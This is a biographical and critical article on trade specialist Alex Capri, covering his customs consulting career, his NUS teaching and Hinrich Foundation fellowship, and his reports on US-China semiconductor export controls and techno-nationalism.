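# Alex Capri: career, posts and writings on trade and technology

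## From US government trade work to KPMG in Hong Kong

Alex Capri is an American trade specialist who writes about technology, supply chains and the rivalry between the United States and China. His main subject is techno-nationalism, meaning policy that ties a country's technological strength to its national security, economic strength and social stability. He published a book of that name in 2024, writes for Forbes Asia and Nikkei Asia, and often comments on trade for the BBC, Bloomberg and CNBC. For most of the 25 years before he began teaching at the National University of Singapore (NUS) in 2015, he worked on customs, dealing with the duty due on shipments and whether they could cross the border.

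Nearly everything published about those years comes from profiles that Capri or his employers supplied. Of these, only Coursalytics' *Alex Capri*, a page on a course-listing site that reproduces a CV under an NUS heading, gives a full set of dates. The dates below come from that CV unless another source is cited.

### Education and government service

Capri earned a bachelor's degree in international relations from the University of Southern California in 1989 and a master's from the London School of Economics in 1995. In early 2020 he told Radu Palamariu, in the podcast episode *Alex Capri Senior Fellow and Lecturer at National University of Singapore*, that he had grown up in nine countries as the son of a US diplomat, and that this drew him to the field. His CV lists the degrees as a BA and a master's in Politics of the World Economy, but Erixon, in the podcast notes *Techno-Nationalism*,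 and the National Press Foundation list them as a B.Sc. and a master's in International Political Economy.

The details of Capri's government years are less certain. In his first-person World Economic Forum profile, *Alexander Capri*, he says he spent ten years in government as "an international trade specialist". Erixon's notes place him at both the Treasury Department and the US Customs Service, while the Hinrich Foundation's short committee profile, *Alex Capri*, mentions only Customs. Both can be true, because the Customs Service was part of the Treasury until 2003, so "Treasury and Customs" could mean two posts or one. Capri told Palamariu that Customs was his first real job and that he worked there on free trade agreements and customs valuation. He did not say which agreements, but the United States had one with Canada from 1989 and one with Canada and Mexico from 1994.

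None of these profiles gives dates for the government service, and the CV omits it. Capri's own account is the only evidence of how long it lasted. His first KPMG post, in 1999, came exactly ten years after his 1989 degree, but in that period he also took the London master's and began adjunct teaching at Pepperdine University's business school in California, where he taught from 1995 to 2000. He could have taught part-time while working full-time, but a degree in London would have been harder to combine with the job, so "ten years" is probably a round number or includes study leave.

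### What a customs adviser does

In 1999 Capri joined KPMG, a large international accounting firm, to lead its trade and customs practice in the western United States. Other officials have also moved from government to advising companies, and importers have good reason to hire people who know how customs officials will read a declaration. KPMG's *Douglas Zuvich* describes a former customs authority auditor who led the firm's whole US customs practice for more than ten years. ICPA (2017), an association of trade-compliance professionals, issued speaker biographies for a China conference that list Capri alongside a former US Customs Service lawyer and a former section chief of China Customs, both of whom had gone on to advise companies.

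The demand comes from companies now making things through global value chains, which spread a product's design, materials, production, assembly and sale over several countries. Parts may cross a border several times before the finished product is sold, and each crossing needs a declaration. A brochure from the firm's Thai practice, KPMG (2020), lists services covering tariff codes, customs valuation, import licences and the handling of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

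The first step is classification, which assigns each product one code in a long tariff schedule, and that code sets the rate of duty. The descriptions overlap, so a machine part can plausibly fit under two or three codes. PwC, another of the big accounting firms, reports that its classification team reviewed and reclassified all the spare parts that two makers of semiconductor equipment were importing into the United States. Capri later worked for the PwC practice that ran this project, though nothing connects him to the project itself.

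Customs valuation rules determine the value on which importers pay duty. This is normally based on the price the buyer paid, but some payments outside the invoice, such as royalties, also count. KPMG (2017) explains that both Chinese rules and the world trade agreement GATT add a royalty to the customs value if it relates to the imported goods and the buyer must pay it as a condition of the sale. Companies and Chinese officials often disagree about whether a royalty relates to the imported goods, especially when a factory pays a foreign firm for technical assistance and also imports materials.

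A product's origin is the country where it legally counts as made, which may differ from the country that shipped it. Origin matters because trade agreements give lower tariff rates only to products that originate in a member country.

In an invented example of how the three interact, a company imports a shipment of control units for factory machinery. The invoice is for $100,000, and the company separately pays the seller a $20,000 royalty that meets both conditions.

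| Invented case | Customs value | Rate | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The importer declares the invoice price under a 4% code | $100,000 | 4% | $4,000 |
| Customs decides that a 10% code applies | $100,000 | 10% | $10,000 |
| Customs also adds the royalty | $120,000 | 10% | $12,000 |
| The importer then proves origin in a trade-agreement country | $120,000 | 2% | $2,400 |

The units are the same in every row. Suppose the agreement requires 40% of a unit's value to come from the member country, and the actual share is 45%. The manufacturer then switches to a cheaper circuit board from elsewhere, and the share drops to 35%. The importer loses the 2% rate and owes $12,000 again, so the new board has to save more than $9,600 per shipment to be worth buying. This is why customs advisers end up discussing where a client should buy its parts.

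Thomson Reuters' *Seventy Percent of Companies Do Not Fully Utilize Free Trade Agreements* (2015), a survey run with KPMG of 446 corporate trade specialists in 11 countries, found that 70% of their companies were not making full use of the agreements open to them. Both sponsors sell help with this problem, so the figure also promotes their services. Even goods that qualify for a lower duty rate under an agreement do not always get it. KPMG's *Harmonising China Free Trade Agreements with bonded zones* (2013) describes Chinese customs officers refusing the lower rate for goods sold out of bonded zones, where importers store goods before paying duty, because nobody had issued guidance on such sales.

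Export controls are separate from customs duties. They require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how may go to certain buyers or countries. In the United States, whether an item needs a licence depends partly on its destination and its five-character Export Control Classification Number, not on its tariff code. Capri told Palamariu in 2020 that much controlled American technology could go to Taiwanese companies without a licence, and that Washington could change this if it chose. The de minimis rule in US export controls resembles the share-of-value test for origin. It is based on how much of a foreign-made product's value is controlled American content.

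### PwC and the Hong Kong practice

Capri moved to PwC in 2003 as a director for Asia Pacific in its customs arm, Worldtrade Management Services. PwC's *About us* describes the group's work as cutting duty costs, making imports and exports run more smoothly, and improving clients' access to markets. Only the CV gives dates for this post, and most of the shorter biographies omit it.

In 2007 he returned to KPMG as a partner and regional leader of its trade and customs practice in Asia. Most profiles place him in Hong Kong, though according to Erixon's notes he worked from both Hong Kong and Singapore. Unusually, some of the evidence for this period does not come from Capri. Two KPMG client bulletins, *Customs will scrutinise ERP system of certain Processing Companies* (January 2011) and *China Customs Implement an Advance Valuation Review System for Imported Goods* (June 2012), list him among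 the firm's Hong Kong contacts. His name is missing from the Hong Kong list in KPMG's *China Customs to carry out paperless customs filing pilot reform* (December 2012), which fits the CV's end date. The two earlier lists give him no title, so "partner and regional leader" still depends on the biographies. The bulletins have no bylines, so they show only what the practice was dealing with while he was there.

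Much of it was processing trade. A factory in China could import materials duty-free if it used them to make goods for export. If it sold the goods at home, it owed the duty, so customs officers wanted the duty-free ("bonded") stock kept separate from everything else. The January 2011 bulletin reports that for large companies and for "enterprises in some industries" that ran their logistics as one system, officials would now also examine the business software to check that it could keep the two sets of records separate. KPMG saw this as a shift from checking results to checking a company's internal controls. It also complained that the circular did not define which companies it meant, and warned that smaller firms might not easily afford the costs.

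In spring 2009, during the economic downturn, two of Capri's KPMG colleagues, one of them a former Chinese customs official, gave a seminar in Guangzhou. The European Chamber's announcement, *Customs Opportunities and Challenges under Slowdown Economy*, said that China's customs service was losing revenue as trade shrank, while exporters were short of orders and looking for savings.

The June 2012 bulletin deals with valuation, the subject Capri says he started on at US Customs. From January 2012 China let importers with a good compliance rating ask for a ruling on the value of their goods before they arrived. Importers had to apply at least 15 days before declaring the shipment, and a ruling lasted 90 days. KPMG welcomed the scheme but found gaps. A ruling generally held only in the customs district that issued it, and by the end of April only eight of the fifteen customs offices in KPMG's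 table had published their procedures. The rules also did not specify how customs would treat royalties or sales between related companies, the cases where importers most need an answer in advance.

The only article from this period that carries Capri's name is *Asia Pacific*, an undated piece he wrote with Pahlman and Kondos for the trade journal International Tax Review. They warned that tax offices in the region were becoming more aware of how transfer pricing and customs affect each other. A transfer price is what one part of a multinational charges another. If a subsidiary pays its parent more for a product, it owes more import duty but reports less profit, and so pays less income tax. Customs officers therefore tend to suspect that the price is too low, and income-tax inspectors that it is too high, so a company that justifies its price to one office may give the other grounds to challenge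 it.

The problem continued after Capri left the firm. Ferretter, who held the regional post at KPMG after him, found in *Asia Pacific* that countries in the region still treated transfer prices differently for customs purposes. EY's *Transfer pricing and customs valuation* (2024) calls the problem "a hot topic" and attributes it to the region's governments applying the world trade rules on valuation unevenly.

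### The post that the short biographies omit

Between his Hong Kong job and his move to a university, Capri was managing director of KPMG's trade and customs practice for the US Southwest from 2013 to 2015, according to his CV. Profiles from the National Press Foundation, the Hinrich Foundation and the business school IMD omit this post and give his KPMG years as 2007 to 2012. The World Economic Forum profile also omits the eight years from 1999 to 2007, placing his ten years in government directly before the Hong Kong job.

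Other sources give the CV a little support. The Indian Speaker Bureau's *Alex Capri* calls him a former "Partner and Managing Director at KPMG", which matches the two titles, but a speakers' agency usually prints what the speaker sends it. The National Press Foundation says he had lived and worked in Asia for 15 years, which roughly fits a start at PwC in 2003 and a break of two or three years in the United States. The simplest explanation for the gap is that a short biography has room for one KPMG job, and the Asian one is more relevant to what he writes about now. By the CV's dates, he had spent about sixteen years in consulting when he joined NUS Business School in 2015.

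## Teaching at NUS, the Hinrich fellowship and current roles

Capri joined NUS Business School in 2015 as a visiting senior fellow, and his first courses there were closely related to his consulting work. According to the CV on Coursalytics, he taught Supply Chain Management with his colleague Mabel Chou. His other courses were Global Supply Chain Management, Managing International Value Chains and Global Operations Strategy, and none of the four had China, technology or security in its title.

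Most of the ten research interests on the same CV relate to customs work, including free trade agreements, transfer pricing, the taxation of global value chains, and non-tariff barriers (rules other than duties that make importing harder, such as testing requirements). Only "Export Controls And Sanctions" clearly relates to what he writes about now. An undated author profile from the publisher BCR also gives his title as visiting senior fellow and emphasises his work with small businesses in emerging economies.

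Capri also taught at NUS's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. In 2017-18 the school offered a course that matched his background, *Trade Policy and Global Value Chains*. The listing on NUSMods, a student timetable site, doesn't include a lecturer's name, so Capri may not have taught it. The first part covered trade in goods and services, foreign investment, intellectual property, trade agreements and the World Trade Organization. The second covered how value chains work in different industries and regions, and how trade agreements deal with them. The course shows how the school approached the subject just before the US-China trade war began in 2018.

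### From trade barriers to techno-nationalism

In 2025 Capri gave two long interviews about his book, one to Erixon and one to Ted Osius of the US-ASEAN Business Council, a trade association for American companies in Southeast Asia. He did not explain in either interview why he had changed subject, but the dates of his work show roughly when he did.

Capri's lecture slides, *Geopolitics and Global Value Chains: 2019 and Beyond*, sort non-tariff barriers into five groups. Four are ordinary trade matters: extra charges, payment conditions, price controls and product standards. The fifth, "National Security", covers sanctions, export licensing and blocked deals. At this stage he still presented export controls as one more obstacle for traders.

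His main case is ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. In 2018 the United States barred American suppliers from selling to the company, then lifted the ban after a $1.4 billion penalty. ZTE had shipped 43 million handsets the year before and was the fourth-biggest phone seller in the American market. In his slide, Capri puts the American share of ZTE's components at about 30%.

Customs advisers make the same kind of parts list to prove a product's origin, but if they get a share wrong, the importer usually just pays more duty. Under an export ban, a 30% share of American parts can stop production altogether. This may be why the subject appealed to Capri, given his training, though he has not said so.

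Much of the slide deck is still about older interests, including small businesses, 3D printing and moving factories closer to customers. It mentions a "tech war" but not techno-nationalism. Capri also lists areas, only some of them related to customs, where the dispute might disrupt value chains next: rare earths, Boeing's sales to China, university research and overseas students, Apple's revenue in China, and Chinese companies' listings on American stock markets.

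Capri used the new term in the headline of his Forbes column of 20 December 2019, *Techno-nationalism: What Is It And How Will It Change Global Commerce?* Seven months earlier, Washington had put Huawei, another Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. *Techno-nationalism and diplomacy* (Capri, 2020) links to the column when discussing how governments use diplomacy to advance their technology policies.

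He was soon commenting on a wider range of subjects. In *Techno-nationalism in US-China row*, a 2020 interview for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, Lin asked him about chips, Chinese digital currency, the pandemic and the American election. In some answers he drew on trade law, explaining for example that a newly tightened US rule stopped foreign chipmakers from supplying Huawei if they used American equipment or software. When asked about a reported hacking attack on Taiwanese technology companies, he said he did not doubt it but had no "specific proof".

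Capri worked on technology from the start, but mainly as a way to help goods move. His CV pairs it with "trade facilitation", and his World Economic Forum profile describes research on how data analytics and connected devices make supply chains more transparent. His later writing is about governments trying to keep technology from each other, but he also kept up his earlier interest. During the pandemic, he wrote a World Economic Forum article on how COVID-19 had sped up the shift to "TradeTech", or technology for conducting trade.

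*Techno-nationalism with Alexander Capri* (2024), an episode of the Singapore bank DBS's podcast Kopi Time, shows how much Capri still draws on customs thinking. He divides traded goods into three layers: strategic goods at the top, harmless goods such as shoes and shampoo at the bottom, and a grey area of dual-use goods between them. In the grey area, even a SIM card or a brake pad may need an export licence if the buyer is on a blacklist.

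The host, DBS's chief economist, suggested that a massage chair had moved up from the harmless layer once its maker added Bluetooth, and Capri agreed. Assigning the chair to a layer is like choosing a tariff code for a machine part, except that the layer may determine whether the company can sell the chair at all.

### The Hinrich Foundation

By 2020 Capri was a research fellow at the Hinrich Foundation, which has published most of his longer reports. Merle A. Hinrich founded it in 2012, according to the foundation's *Advancing sustainable global trade*. In 1970 Hinrich had started Asian Sources, now Global Sources, a Hong Kong media group that connected Asian manufacturers with Western buyers, according to the foundation's *Our story*.

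The Hinrich Foundation says its mission is to strengthen the global trading system. It supports multilateral and regional trade agreements and opposes "protectionism and the weaponization of trade". It commissions and publishes research, and runs education programmes. It describes itself as an endowed not-for-profit, "unaligned with any government or corporate interest".

Because the foundation has an endowment, it does not need to please a client or donor with each report. It still advocates open trade, and a fellow who concluded that tariffs generally work well would be contradicting his publisher. The foundation may also influence which subjects Capri writes about, since it commissions research. He and the foundation share the copyright in *Techno-nationalism and diplomacy*, while the slides carry only his name. The foundation's profile of Capri does not give the terms of the fellowship,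 such as whether it pays him a salary or a fee for each report.

Some evidence suggests that he can depart from the foundation's position. In 2020, when he was already a fellow, he told Lin he could not think of a better way to unite the United States than to name China as a technological and economic rival. In 2025 he told Erixon that the old criticisms of industrial policy "need to be reconsidered" and that governments would have to subsidise new supply chains. Neither view fits easily with opposing protectionism. But he expressed both in interviews, so they are better evidence of what he can say elsewhere than of what the foundation would print.

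The Hinrich Foundation has also helped Capri reach journalists. In 2020 it paid for a National Press Foundation briefing on techno-nationalism, where he appeared with Yukon Huang of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, and Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, which works on defence policy. The National Press Foundation was solely responsible for the content, and its summary cited Capri's review of the semiconductor industry. The panellists did not all agree. Capri described China as "way, way behind" in semiconductors, while Rasser thought it was level with the United States or ahead in genomics, quantum science and AI. Huang argued that export bans would hurt the United States more than China in the long run.

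Capri advised the reporters to read the Federal Register, where the US government publishes proposed changes to trade rules. He briefed National Press Foundation audiences again on drones in 2021 and on the end of "hyper globalization" in July 2022. In October 2021 he spoke to the Association of Foreign Press Correspondents USA in a webinar that the foundation supported and wrote up as *The weaponization of global value chains* (2021).

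Outside his work for Hinrich, he has written columns for Forbes Asia and Nikkei Asia, as well as pieces for TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology. Erixon describes him as a regular panellist for the World Economic Forum. In 2025 he was one of six contributors to a roundtable on the new US tariffs for Fulcrum, a Southeast Asian commentary site.

His consulting is a stronger reason for caution than the fellowship. According to Erixon's notes, Capri advises corporate boards on techno-nationalism. He is also a senior adviser to BowerGroupAsia, a firm that helps companies deal with government policy, mainly in the Indo-Pacific. Clients value such advice more when they expect politics to disrupt their supply chains. In *Alex Capri Interview* (2025), the conversation with Osius, he said of companies' efforts to restructure that "there's a lot of money to be made". He meant for the firms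 that will build, finance and secure the new supply chains, but advisers benefit too. This gives him a commercial interest in the trend he describes, though it does not make his forecasts wrong.

In an undated *Insights & News* item, BowerGroupAsia announces a Hinrich report on climate change and clean technology as the work of "BGA Senior Advisor Alex Capri".

### Current roles

NUS Business School's *Faculty Directory* listed Capri in September 2026 as an adjunct senior lecturer in Analytics and Operations. The directory lists this title separately from "Senior Lecturer" but does not define "adjunct". At most universities, an adjunct is not on the permanent faculty and teaches part-time or on a limited contract, often alongside other work. Adjuncts are common at the school, making up ten of the first 20 people in the directory.

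Many profiles omit "adjunct" from Capri's title, as does his own course outline. *Managing Geopolitics in International Business* (Capri, 2026) sets out a five-day NUS MBA course scheduled for 19 to 23 October 2026. The course differs greatly from those he taught when he arrived. Its cases cover Huawei's access to semiconductors, TikTok and the politics of data, the Chinese carmaker BYD's expansion abroad, the chip designer Nvidia's position between Washington and Beijing, and the Emirati AI company G42's relations with the United States.

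Students also study sanctions, digital money, carbon border taxes and food security. Class participation and debates count for 40% of the grade. Quizzes, homework and in-class exercises count for 30%, and the rest comes from a "7-Minute Memo" and an interview. The reading includes Capri's publications and book.

The outline describes a "real-time case study approach", but its cases and topics are the same as in the 2025 version of *Managing Geopolitics in International Business*. The daily timetable still has the 2025 dates, 13 to 17 October. Capri assigns current readings separately, so the classes may have changed more than the outline.

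The business school IMD describes his position at NUS differently. In March 2026 its profile called him a former visiting senior fellow at both the Business School and the Lee Kuan Yew School, and mentioned no current post at either. The fellowship seems to have ended by April 2024, when a speaker biography used by the corporate network EICN for an event in Tokyo called him a "former Senior Fellow and current Senior Lecturer". IMD has the old title right but omits the job that followed it. A World Economic Forum page uses both titles, with "Senior Lecturer" in the heading and "Senior Fellow" in the text.

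The table gives the latest dated source for each role. For web profiles, the date is when the page carried that text, and Capri's details may have changed since the text was written. In November 2025, for instance, the Hinrich Foundation's profile still listed his book as due out in August 2024.

| Role | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adjunct senior lecturer, NUS Business School | NUS Business School | September 2026 |
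| Lecturer, Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy | Indian Speaker Bureau | May 2026 |
| Research fellow, Hinrich Foundation | IMD | March 2026 |
| Senior adviser, BowerGroupAsia | IMD | March 2026 |
| Senior fellow, Australian Strategic Policy Institute | Erixon | June 2025 |
| Board member, Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, Purdue University | Erixon | June 2025 |

The NUS Business School post is the best supported, because the school lists him and he had a course scheduled for that autumn. For the Lee Kuan Yew School, the newest source is a commercial speakers' agency, though Erixon and the introduction to the Osius interview also described him in 2025 as teaching there. Hinrich and BowerGroupAsia each list his role on their own sites, and IMD's site lists both. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Krach Institute positions appear only in Erixon's notes, and IMD's later profile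 mentions neither.

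## The 2020 semiconductor report and the papers that followed

In January 2020 the Hinrich Foundation published *Semiconductors at the Heart of the US-China Tech War* (Capri, 2020), a report of almost 90 pages on how the rivalry between the US and China was changing the computer chip trade. It is the clearest example of Capri applying his customs training to technology. He asked where companies make chips, who leads the industry and whether China could make its own. He also asked how firms would respond to export controls, and whether the American and Chinese chip industries were bound to decouple by separating their supply chains, investment and research.

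Capri lists interviews with chip-company managers and questionnaires among his methods, but he doesn't say how many there were of either or report any questionnaire results. He presents the interviews as the opinions of unnamed executives. Most of the figures come from consultants, newspapers, government documents and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which lobbies for American chipmakers. A few sources are weak. For example, his claim that Huawei put 10,000 engineers on round-the-clock shifts to cope with American restrictions rests on a page from the question-and-answer site Quora.

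### Who depended on whom

China spent about $300 billion on imported chips in 2018, more than it spent on foreign oil. Chinese companies supplied less than 5% of the world market and were at least two generations behind in chips for consumer electronics, according to SIA figures that Capri cites. The industry names each generation in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs, was selling 7-nanometre chips. SMIC, China's most advanced manufacturer, was struggling to produce good 28-nanometre chips in quantity.

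Capri gives inconsistent figures for China's own chip output. He puts it at 9% of consumption in one paragraph and 16% in the next. He says Chinese-owned firms made half of it, but his dollar figures, $4.7 billion out of $23.8 billion, put their share at about a fifth. By any of these figures, China bought most of its chips from foreign companies, so his main point holds.

HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, illustrates the problem better than the totals. It had designed a phone processor as good as Apple's but licensed essential technology from the British firm Arm and relied on TSMC for manufacturing. Capri noted that TSMC might still need American production technology, which would leave Huawei exposed to US controls. Washington targeted this dependence four months later.

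American companies depended on China too. Huawei bought about $11 billion of chips from them in 2018. Early that year Qualcomm was getting more than 60% of its revenue from China, Micron over 50% and Broadcom about 45%. Capri argues that a customer lost to export controls rarely comes back, and that the lost sales would have paid for research.

These percentages overstate the dependence on Chinese buyers, because China assembles most of the world's smartphones. A Qualcomm chip that goes into a phone in Shenzhen can count as a Chinese sale even if someone in Ohio buys the phone. Broadcom's $2 billion cut to its 2019 revenue forecast is better evidence because it followed the ban on Huawei. General uncertainty about the dispute also contributed to the cut, however. Samsung, meanwhile, sold more chips to Huawei and other Chinese firms.

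Capri dates Huawei's place on the Entity List to May 2019 in one chapter and to 2018 in another. May 2019 is correct.

### Following the codes

The customs approach is most visible where Capri follows Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs) along the supply chain. The first character of an ECCN is a digit for the broad category, such as 3 for electronics. The second is a letter for the type of item: A for finished equipment and components, B for production and test equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for know-how. Capri gives codes for each stage of a chip's life, including these:

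| Stage | Item | ECCN |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Software for designing chips | 3D003 |
| Materials | Photoresists (light-sensitive coatings) | 3C002 |
| Production | Chipmaking equipment | 3B001 |
| Testing | Test equipment | 3B002 |
| Final use | Mass-market software | 5D992 |
| Final use | Software for military aircraft | 9D610 |

An ECCN still matters after goods have crossed a border, when a tariff code no longer does, because a later sale to a different buyer or country, or for a different use, may need its own licence. A manufacturer therefore has to know the ECCNs of parts that its suppliers bought from other suppliers. If it gets them wrong, it risks fines, prosecution or the loss of its right to export.

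Capri uses photoresists to show how much depends on the buyer. The restricted Chinese organisations he names include universities, chip manufacturers and freight companies. He adds banks and private individuals, but some of these come from a separate Treasury list that bars Americans from almost all dealings with those on it, whatever the goods. He also writes that even an email to someone on that list counts as a "deemed export", but the term means releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States.

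### A $250 chip in a $950 device

The de minimis threshold for controlled American content is usually 25% of a foreign product's value, or 10% for embargoed countries such as Iran. In Capri's example, a British company puts an American chip into a towed hydrophone array, a string of underwater microphones, and wants to sell the array to Russia.

| | US chip | British device | US share | US licence for Russia |
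|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | $250 | $950 | 26.3% | Needed |
| Changed prices | $200 | $1,000 | 20% | Not needed |

The device is the same in both rows. Raising its price to $1,000 would have been enough, even with the chip's price unchanged, because the rule applies only above 25%. Britain's own export controls would still apply.

In an endnote, Capri warns that arbitrary discounts and prices not set at arm's length (as independent companies would set them) are unacceptable and could break the rule. The warning is essential because the second row would show such a manipulation if only the prices had changed. It is also hard to find, because the endnotes are out of order and this one's number appears in the text after a sentence about the takeover of a German robot maker.

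A company can legitimately lower the share by buying some technology or doing more of the work outside the United States. If related companies cut the price between them to avoid an export licence, customs and income-tax inspectors could also take an interest, as with the transfer prices Capri dealt with at KPMG.

Under the second incorporation rule, controlled American content stopped counting toward the de minimis threshold once the standalone foreign product containing it was built into another foreign product. For example, a US processor on a foreign circuit board no longer counted when the board went into a foreign laptop. Huawei had told its suppliers to use this rule. Capri warned that Washington could withdraw the rule, which existed only as official guidance, or lower the threshold.

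He concluded that chip companies would restructure their supply chains and routinely avoid export controls by legal means. Companies that stayed in China would run separate operations there and keep their most valuable technology elsewhere. Separate operations would cost more because they lose some of the savings of global scale, and they could produce companies that cannot compete abroad. His example is Japan's NEC, which did well at home with phones built to local standards but gave up on smartphones in 2013.

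Capri thought the industry's best hope in the short term was to lobby for exemptions. He also wrote that if China's industrial policies had worked, the United States and its allies should consider borrowing some of them. The Hinrich Foundation published this despite its opposition to protectionism, so Capri was free to depart from its position in its publications as well as in interviews.

### The rules that overtook the example

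In May 2020 the Commerce Department tightened the foreign direct product rule. Unlike the de minimis rule, which depends on what is inside a product, this rule depends on the technology used to make it. *Strategic US-China decoupling in the tech sector* (Capri, 2020), published that June, explains why the change threatened Huawei. TSMC manufactured HiSilicon's chips with equipment from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and three American firms controlled 90% of the market for chip-design tools.

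The May rule covered chips that manufacturers made to Huawei's designs, so Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. In August the department extended the rule to foreign-made chips produced with specified American technology whenever Huawei was a party to the sale or the chips were going into its products.

For Huawei, this made the price example irrelevant. A TSMC processor might contain no American parts and still need a licence because of the machines that made it. Moving work out of the United States would not help unless the manufacturer also replaced its American tools. Capri (2021) recognised this in *Techno-nationalism via semiconductors*, writing that the department had set out to end the "de minimis game".

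Capri overstates the reach of the 2020 rule change when he writes that it effectively cut off any company on a restricted list. It applied only to Huawei and its listed affiliates. SMIC was added to the Entity List that December, but the American share of a foreign product's value still helped determine whether US controls covered its sale to SMIC.

In the January report, Capri had considered how Washington might stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. It could deny Taiwan easy access to American equipment and designs, but he thought this unlikely because American firms also needed TSMC's chips. He expected pressure on Taiwan's politicians instead. He did not discuss the direct product rule, which Washington later used to exploit TSMC's reliance on American technology, although a version of the rule already existed.

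Capri recounts that Huawei pressed TSMC for two million extra 7-nanometre chips before the grace period ended, and that by September it had stopped producing its best processors. But in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, which Capri had described as struggling at 28 nanometres.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, expanded them from named companies to the whole of China. It restricted sales there of powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. It also applied new direct product rules to foreign-made chips. The thresholds for AI chips were based on how fast a chip could calculate and exchange data with other chips.

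Companies responded to the new thresholds much as Capri had described them responding to the old one. Nvidia designed a version of its leading AI chip for China that stayed just under the limit on data exchange, and the bureau redrew the limits in October 2023 to cover that chip. Companies could still legally and profitably design products to stay under a limit, but they could no longer get under one by changing the price.

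The bureau also lowered the de minimis threshold, as Capri had warned it could. In December 2024 it set the threshold at zero for certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment bound for China, with exemptions for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands. In the January 2020 report, Capri mentions a zero threshold only for military goods, giving the example of a $1,000 navigation component that could bring a whole Boeing 737 under arms-export rules.

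His advice about lobbying has held up better than his calculations. In January 2026, after a long campaign by Nvidia, the bureau replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell chips such as the company's H200 to China. The broader forecast of separate products and supply chains for China also held up.

### Why Capri expected decoupling to last

As background to the controls, Capri examines in the June 2020 paper how China built its technology companies. He argues that state support helped Huawei undercut its rivals, and that Washington would respond with controls and its own subsidies. He cites a Wall Street Journal estimate of $75 billion in state assistance to Huawei. Chinese state banks also lent money to Huawei's customers. In 2009 Pakistan took an interest-free loan of $124 million to buy surveillance equipment for its capital, on condition that Huawei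 got the contract without competition.

Western companies contributed to China's rise by licensing their older technology to Chinese partners and moving production to China. The licensing fees helped pay for the companies' next products, and this approach worked as long as the companies stayed ahead. Eventually some of the partners caught up, and by then much of the manufacturing was in China.

Not all of the $75 billion is a subsidy, because $46 billion of it is loans and credit lines. If Huawei repays a loan, the subsidy is only what it saves by borrowing on better terms. Capri also credits Huawei's research spending and its engineers, and he mentions the objection that the American firm Cisco received about $44 billion in defence contracts, grants and tax breaks.

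He uses "strategic" decoupling to mean that sensitive industries will separate while much other business continues. His example is Apple, which was deepening its ties with a Chinese supplier to get closer to Chinese buyers while discussing a move of nearly a fifth of its production capacity to India. This supports him better than his main statistic, the consultancy Kearney's finding of a record shift in 2019 from Asian imports towards American manufacturing. Tariffs can cause such a shift by reducing imports, without any factory moving home.

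Capri looked to research partnerships and alliances, rather than export controls, to keep the United States ahead in the long run. They were the subject of his next papers. By June 2021 he had also written for Hinrich about the innovation race, diplomacy, corporate governance and India as a technology hub. The diplomacy paper is the closest to his earlier work on trade agreements. In it, he argues that countries were turning to bilateral deals because the World Trade Organization had failed to produce rules for digital trade.

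### The 2021 sequels and Taiwan's "silicon shield"

In June 2021 Capri published two sequels to the semiconductor report. Part 2, *Techno-nationalism via semiconductors*, is about bringing chip manufacturing back to the United States, whose share of world capacity had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12%. Capri expected politics to outweigh the cost, which was at least 30% higher than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. He estimated that $50 billion of government support over five years would raise the American share only to about 15%.

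Part 2 contains several factual errors. Capri says the Chinese internet company Alibaba was on the Entity List, but it was not. He dates the blocked sale of Xcerra, an American maker of chip-testing equipment, to February 2021 instead of 2018. He also says an order by President Biden required "China-free" supply chains, when it called for reviews of supply-chain risks.

Part 3, *China's microchip ambitions* (Capri, 2021), returns to whether China could make its own chips. Beijing wanted domestic production to meet 70% of the country's needs by 2025, but Chinese manufacturers had only 6% of domestic sales in 2020. The government was backing Chinese "mirrors" of individual American suppliers, such as Naura for Applied Materials. Capri thought money alone would not be enough, because the leading firms had decades of trial and error behind them. He thought the target might be decades away, and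 China did miss it.

He saw real progress in memory chips, where the state-backed company YMTC was mass-producing advanced products and undercutting competitors. He wrote that YMTC would have to avoid Huawei's fate, but the October 2022 controls covered equipment for making the kind of 128-layer memory chip he had singled out, and the United States added YMTC to the Entity List that December.

He was less convincing on Huawei's move into chips for electric cars. He expected these chips to escape export controls because they were less advanced, but the August 2020 rule, as he describes it in the same paper, depended on the use of American technology and had no exemption for older chips.

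Part 3 also discusses the "silicon shield", the idea that Taiwan is safe because China, the United States and everyone else need its chips too much to risk a war. Capri calls this a false assumption because political forces could have unintended consequences. He points to rising tension across the Taiwan Strait and to speculation that Xi Jinping wanted unification as a legacy. He also cites COVID-19, power cuts and a drought that had reduced the island's water supply, and argues that the world should make more of its chips elsewhere.

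Those last risks are good reasons to spread production, but they do not show that the shield fails. A drought can stop a factory whether or not China fears the consequences of an invasion. Capri also overstates the concentration when he says Taiwanese firms do more than 60% of the world's chip manufacturing. That is their share of contract manufacturing revenue, which leaves out companies such as Intel that make their own chips.

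Capri had a stronger argument in the January 2020 report, where he mentioned American planning for a forced unification in which China acquired Taiwan's chip industry. In that case the factories could be a reason for China to attack as well as to hold back. If the factories do offer Taiwan some protection, moving production elsewhere, as Capri recommends, would weaken it, a drawback he does not discuss.

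## The book Techno-Nationalism and his forecasts

Capri's book *Techno-Nationalism: How It's Reshaping Trade, Geopolitics and Society* grew out of his papers for the Hinrich Foundation. According to the foundation's launch announcement, it draws largely on research the foundation commissioned. Chuin Wei Yap, his commissioning editor there since July 2022, lists papers on data, satellites, data centres, undersea cables, Chinese technology policy and the AI arms race. Four of these clearly correspond to chapters in the book, and three more chapters cover the subjects of the 2020 and 2021 semiconductor papers.

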